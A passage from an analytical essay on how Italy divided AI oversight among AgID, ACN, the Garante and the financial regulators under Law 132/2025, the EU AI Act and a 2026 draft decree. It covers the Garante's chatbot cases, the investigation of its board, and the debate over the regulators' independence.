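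The other two cases have not produced a known court ruling. In the Replika case, which the board decided with Scorza present, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) fined Luka, the American company that runs the chatbot, €5 million. A court challenge is pending, according to the Garante's press notice. For DeepSeek, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) restricted the use of Italian users' data with immediate effect. The order came within days of the chatbot's first millions of downloads, according to a summary of the year's work by Garante Privacy (2026). It was still in force in March 2026.

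These cases show that the Garante can act quickly against a large company, but no court has yet confirmed its view of how the GDPR applies to chatbots. The ChatGPT ruling is weak evidence of incompetence, because the judge thought the question new enough to let each side pay its own costs. The AI Act also has no one-stop-shop like the GDPR's.

The chatbot cases are also a poor guide to what an Italian AI authority will do. The Commission's AI Office would now normally supervise ChatGPT and DeepSeek, because each runs on its developer's own general-purpose model. Italy's authorities will deal more with employers, hospitals and police forces. The Sari and Foodinho cases are much closer to that work, and Foodinho is the one where Stanzione could point to a win in court. The Rome judge cited the same Cassation ruling for the principle that the Garante can sanction an Italian company that makes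 its own decisions about personal data.

### The investigation of the board

The case for the Garante also depends on trust in the people who run it. When Scorza resigned, Rome prosecutors were already investigating the board for alleged embezzlement and corruption, following reports on the television programme *Report*. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the allegations include careless use of public money and official cars, and light penalties for companies with which members had personal ties. The cases at issue involve Meta and the airline ITA Airways. Scorza denied any responsibility and blamed the authority's crisis on outside factors. He called the journalists' and prosecutors' inquiries useful to democracy, but objected that they could damage an independent authority so badly before anyone had established wrongdoing. He said he resigned to help restore trust in the Garante, though until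 the day before he had said he would stay. No outcome of the criminal investigation appears to be public. In June 2026, Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* reported that the Court of Auditors was also looking into the board's expenses, including untraceable taxi rides and disputed reimbursements. The authority has continued to take on large companies. In *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*, Panetta discusses an €805 million fine on Meta, the largest in the authority's history, although that case concerned electronic privacy, not AI. If prosecutors proved the allegation about light penalties, it would show that a regulator free from ministers can still be too close to companies, a risk that Scorza's argument about government doesn't cover.

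## Why Italy chose AgID and ACN, and what its critics propose

The government had chosen AgID and ACN by the spring of 2024, long before the investigation of the Garante's board, so the scandal played no part in the decision, which had more to do with cybersecurity and economic policy.

### The government's reasons

Article 3 of Law 132/2025 calls cybersecurity an "essential precondition" for respecting rights in developing and using AI, and requires security controls throughout a system's life. Someone who tampers with a hospital's diagnostic software can harm patients even if the provider's paperwork is in order. Servizio Studi di Senato e Camera, in its dossier on the bill, connects ACN's work on AI to a recital of the AI Act about resisting such attacks. ACN already tests technology for networks the country depends on, so on this view it is better prepared than a privacy regulator to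 examine an AI system.

The economic reason is that Italy adopts AI slowly. According to the same dossier, only 7% of small firms and 15% of medium-sized ones had started AI projects, and public administration accounted for 6% of a market worth €1.2 billion in 2024. It also cites a Google-commissioned study, which estimates that generative AI could raise Italy's GDP by 8% within ten years, but by only 2% if adoption came five years late. Google sells the technology, so there is reason to be cautious about the exact figures, but they help explain why the government wanted the AI authorities to take part in its economic planning.

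Under Article 19 of the law, the prime minister's office drafts the national AI strategy in agreement with AgID and ACN, and a committee of ministers approves it at least every two years. AgID then helps monitor the results. An independent authority would fit badly into this arrangement, because it would help write government policy and then supervise the ministries that carry it out.

The explanatory report that the Senato della Repubblica printed with the 2026 draft decree adds an argument about specialisation. One general authority supervises the market, and others join it only where they have specific know-how, as the financial regulators do. When the cabinet gave the draft preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano said that Italy was the first nation with a comprehensive national law on AI. *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* (Briotti, 2026)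 reports that he also said the decrees came out of constant dialogue with the EU. In its press release, reproduced in ANCE's *Consiglio dei ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), the government said that AI is a resource only if an ethical and humanistic vision governs it.

The security argument is valid but limited, because a hiring tool can be safe from hackers and still mark down women. Detecting that bias takes knowledge of discrimination and employment as well as computing. Senator Enrico Borghi of the opposition party Italia Viva also doubted that ACN could solve the country's security problems with the way it recruits staff, according to the record of the final debate, Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025).

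### What Article 20 assigns to each body

AgID promotes AI in general and is Italy's notifying authority. ACN is the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact for the EU, and it also promotes AI in cybersecurity. The two agencies jointly run the regulatory sandboxes, after consulting the defence ministry on AI with both civilian and military uses and the justice ministry on AI for the courts.

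Article 20 leaves the Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS in charge of the financial uses that the AI Act reserves for them. It also sets up a coordination committee in the prime minister's office. Its members are the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of the government's digital transformation department, and the financial regulators attend when a matter concerns them. The Garante asked for a seat in 2024 but did not get one.

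Paragraph 4 preserves the "competences, tasks and powers" of the Garante, and those of AGCOM as Italy's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. It gives neither regulator any new power under the AI Act. If someone posted an unlabelled AI-made video of a real person on an Italian video platform, ACN would deal with the missing label, AGCOM with how the platform handled complaints about the video, and the Garante with the use of the person's face and voice.

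Until the AI Act is fully in effect, the law also requires the justice ministry to consult AgID and ACN before it authorises the use of AI in the ordinary courts. The ministry does not have to consult the Garante, although courts are one of the areas where the AI Act requires the most independent supervision.

### How much independence is enough

Both sides agree that Article 70 of the AI Act requires authorities to act independently and impartially, but they disagree about whether a body that answers to the prime minister can do so.

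Ilaria Speziale, a jurist at the University of Bologna, criticizes the Italian choice in *Le autorità nazionali per l'intelligenza artificiale. Prime riflessioni critiche* (2026), testing it against Article 70 and arguing for genuinely independent oversight of high-risk systems. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, also points out that both agencies are government authorities. In the Senate's final debate, Marco Lombardo of the centrist party Azione said that if anyone had to have the job, it should be independent authorities, not agencies the government creates and appoints.

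The government has a better legal answer than its ministers have usually given. The AI Act's words "independently, impartially and without bias" already appeared in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. Many of the authorities under that law are ministries, including Italy's business ministry. If a ministry can meet this standard when it checks toys, the same words can hardly prevent a government agency from checking the AI in those toys.

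Article 70 requires less independence than EU law does when a regulator must be entirely outside government. The GDPR requires "complete independence" for data protection authorities, as did the directive before it. In 2010 the EU Court of Justice held that Germany had breached that standard by letting regional governments supervise the data protection authorities responsible for private companies. The court considered the mere risk of political influence enough for a breach.

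The critics can reply that the AI Act covers more than products. A ministry has little reason to shield a toy manufacturer, but under the AI Act it may have to inspect another ministry. Article 70 also says that independence must protect the objectivity of the authority's work, and that objectivity depends on what else the authority does.

ACN has a possible conflict of interest that has received less attention than its link to the prime minister. Article 23 of Law 132/2025 lets the state invest up to €1 billion, through venture capital funds, in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. ACN has representatives on the funds' governing bodies, so it may have to investigate a company it has helped to finance. The representatives are unpaid, which removes a personal motive, but the agency still has an interest in the investment doing well. Parliament could fix this by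 taking ACN off those bodies, without changing the rest of the system.

Article 70 probably allows a government agency to supervise most AI systems, provided its other interests don't influence the work. The exceptions are the systems in Article 74(8), such as those for police and courts.

### The Commission's opinion and Parliament's response

The European Commission raised that exception in a "detailed opinion" sent to Italy on 5 November 2024, while the bill was still in the Senate. EU countries must send the Commission drafts of certain technical rules, including rules on digital services, before adopting them. If the Commission sees a possible obstacle to the single market, it can issue a detailed opinion, and the government must then report how it intends to respond.

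Much of it concerned overlaps with the AI Act. The Commission also reminded Italy that any authority supervising the Article 74(8) systems must be as independent as a data protection authority under the police data directive. That supported the narrower request the Garante's board had made in August, but not Stanzione's claim to the whole job.

The Senate removed some of the bill's overlaps with the AI Act. It rewrote the definitions of AI systems and models to refer to those in the Act, as the parliamentary dossier records, and dropped a separate Italian duty to label AI-made content. But AgID and ACN kept their roles, and no article gave the Garante oversight of the systems covered by Article 74(8) of the Act.

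The Chamber of Deputies passed its version in June 2025 by 136 votes to 94, with five abstentions. The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, voted against. In the headline of its dossier, Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the party criticises missing resources and weak protection for workers and sensitive data, but does not mention the choice of authorities.

When the bill returned to the Senate in September, the rapporteur, Senator Rosa, listed the clause preserving the Garante's powers among the Chamber's improvements. The clause did not address the Commission's point, because the Garante had no powers under Article 74(8) to preserve. Parliament left the matter to the government, which had twelve months to define the authorities' powers by decree. Senator Mazzella of the Five Star Movement objected to this kind of delegation in general, because it takes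 a stage of lawmaking away from Parliament. His objection matters more than usual here, because the government was deciding the powers of agencies it directs.

### France's division of the work

Speziale compares Italy with France, which has divided the work differently. Under the plan the French government published in September 2025, the DGCCRF, a consumer protection office inside the economy ministry, coordinates the authorities. The data protection authority, CNIL, covers many of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including employment. Other regulators cover their own fields, and the state's cybersecurity agency provides technical support.

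The comparison with France supports both sides. France also puts part of a ministry at the centre, so Italy is not the only country to think Article 70 allows this. But a job applicant in France who suspects hiring software of discrimination could turn to an independent authority under the AI Act, while one in Italy would turn to ACN. The French plan also uses cybersecurity engineers without making their agency the main supervisor, which weakens the argument that Italy had to give ACN that role because of its skills.

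### A new authority

Three civil society groups, Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and the Hermes Center, called for a new independent authority for AI instead of the agencies or the Garante. The Democratic Party's Senate bill 1245 took the same approach.

A new authority's main advantage over the Garante would be broader expertise. It could be as independent of ministers as the Garante while hiring engineers, labour specialists and experts on discrimination from the start. Its staff would not treat every case as a question about personal data, the risk Cappai saw in the Garante's record on generative AI. The authority would also have no duty to promote AI.

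But it would cost more and take longer. Parliament would have to pass a law, choose the members and find money for offices and staff, whereas Law 132/2025 relies on existing budgets. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, the delay would be less serious than it looked in 2024, but Italy would now also have to undo a working arrangement.

A new authority would not end the overlap with the Garante either, so the employer in the hiring example would still face two regulators. A separate body may also lack independence. Spain's AI agency, for example, is new and specialised but belongs to the ministry for digital transformation. Independence depends on who appoints the members and who can remove them. If Parliament chose them, as it does for the Garante, the parties would still influence the appointments.

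### Who supervises what under the 2026 decree

When the government sent the draft decree to Parliament in July 2026, it asked the committees to start work urgently, although it was still waiting for the opinions of the Garante, ACN and AgID. Article 5 of the draft finally gives the Garante responsibility for the systems in Article 74(8) of the AI Act. It lists ACN, the Bank of Italy, CONSOB, IVASS and the Garante as market surveillance authorities, with ACN responsible for whatever the others do not cover.

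| AI system | Authority under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | ACN |
| A council's high-risk system for deciding on welfare benefits | ACN |
| A bank's credit scoring | Bank of Italy |
| An insurer's risk assessment for life or health policies | IVASS |
| Facial recognition for the police | Garante |
| Facial recognition for a private company's security | ACN |
| AI in a toy or a lift | ACN, together with the authority for that product |

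CONSOB does not appear in the table because the current version of Annex III contains no high-risk use that falls to it.

A job applicant who suspects that hiring software treated them unfairly can complain to ACN, which can open a case unless the complaint is plainly unfounded. ACN can also act on a report of a serious incident, a tip from another authority or its own checks, and its inspectors can arrive without notice. If the breach is minor, ACN may order the company to stop instead of fining it, but a company that ignores the order faces a fine up to a third higher than the one for the original breach.

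If the applicant also complains under the GDPR, that case goes to the Garante. Under the draft, the authorities must coordinate and share information, but the two cases remain separate. This is close to the duplication Stanzione warned about in 2024, although a good agreement between the authorities could save the employer from producing the same documents twice.

The prime minister also has influence over how ACN inspects the government's own systems. Under Article 15 of the draft, ACN proposes rules for how it exercises its inspection powers, and the prime minister adopts them by decree. The decree doesn't let the prime minister decide a particular case.

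The Garante is the market surveillance authority for police facial recognition, and ACN has no general supervisory role over these high-risk systems. When a police biometric system needs an outside conformity assessment, the AI Act has the Article 74(8) authority, here the Garante, carry it out. The Garante could therefore approve a system before the police use it and later have to investigate the same system, when it might be reluctant to find fault with its own assessment. Scorza argued for separating promotion from supervision, but combining assessment with supervision carries a similar risk.

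The Garante's share has two limits. If a police system is not high-risk, ACN supervises it and the Garante only cooperates. Article 6 of Law 132/2025 also excludes some police work against serious crime from the law's scope when its purpose is national security. Borghi told the Senate that he would be even more worried if the security bodies could use AI regardless of Parliament's text than if they couldn't use it at all. According to Briotti, interior minister Matteo Piantedosi promised in June that police AI would not become a "Big Brother". The companion decree sets the rules for police use of AI.

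Teresa Numerico, who teaches the philosophy of technology at Roma Tre University, criticised the arrangement before the Chamber's transport committee on 21 July. In the written submission *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*, Numerico (2026) called the system of two authorities cumbersome and noted that neither is autonomous from the government. Separating certification from inspection is common in product law and causes little trouble by itself. Sharing the inspections among so many bodies is harder. When ACN and a product authority disagree about who has jurisdiction, for example, the business ministry has to call a meeting to settle it.

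### The Garante's opinion of July 2026

The Garante's board gave its opinion on the draft on 14 July 2026, six months after Scorza had left. Stanzione and two other members took part. The opinion, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), is favourable and does not reopen the question of who should be the main authority. It sets four conditions:

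- The Garante should be able to issue guidelines and recommendations in its own area, as the draft lets AgID, ACN and the financial regulators do.
- Its AI fines should follow the procedure in the Privacy Code, including the rule on where the money goes.
- The decree should say whether the state is directly responsible for the conformity assessments that the Garante carries out.
- The Garante should take part in sandbox projects that use personal data, because the AI Act requires it.

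The condition on fines matters because the Privacy Code returns half the proceeds to the authority's own fund. The board also wrote that its funding was insufficient for its many tasks, including the new ones. Those new tasks are a small part of the job for which Stanzione had presented the Garante as the cheaper choice in 2024. Money from fines would help the authority, but it would also give it a financial reason to impose them.

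Article 40 of the draft forbids employers to leave decisions such as hiring and dismissal to software alone. A person with real and autonomous power must make the final decision, and the worker can ask for a clear explanation of the part AI played. The board also suggested extending the ban to evaluations that could significantly affect the employment relationship. Without this change, an employer could comply with the ban even if an automated performance score had largely determined the outcome before a manager signed anything.

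The opinion did not bind the government, which adopted the decree in October with the same broad division of roles. Scorza does not appear to have commented publicly on the decree. His known remarks on the choice of authorities date from 2024, when the bill was new and the Garante still hoped to change it.
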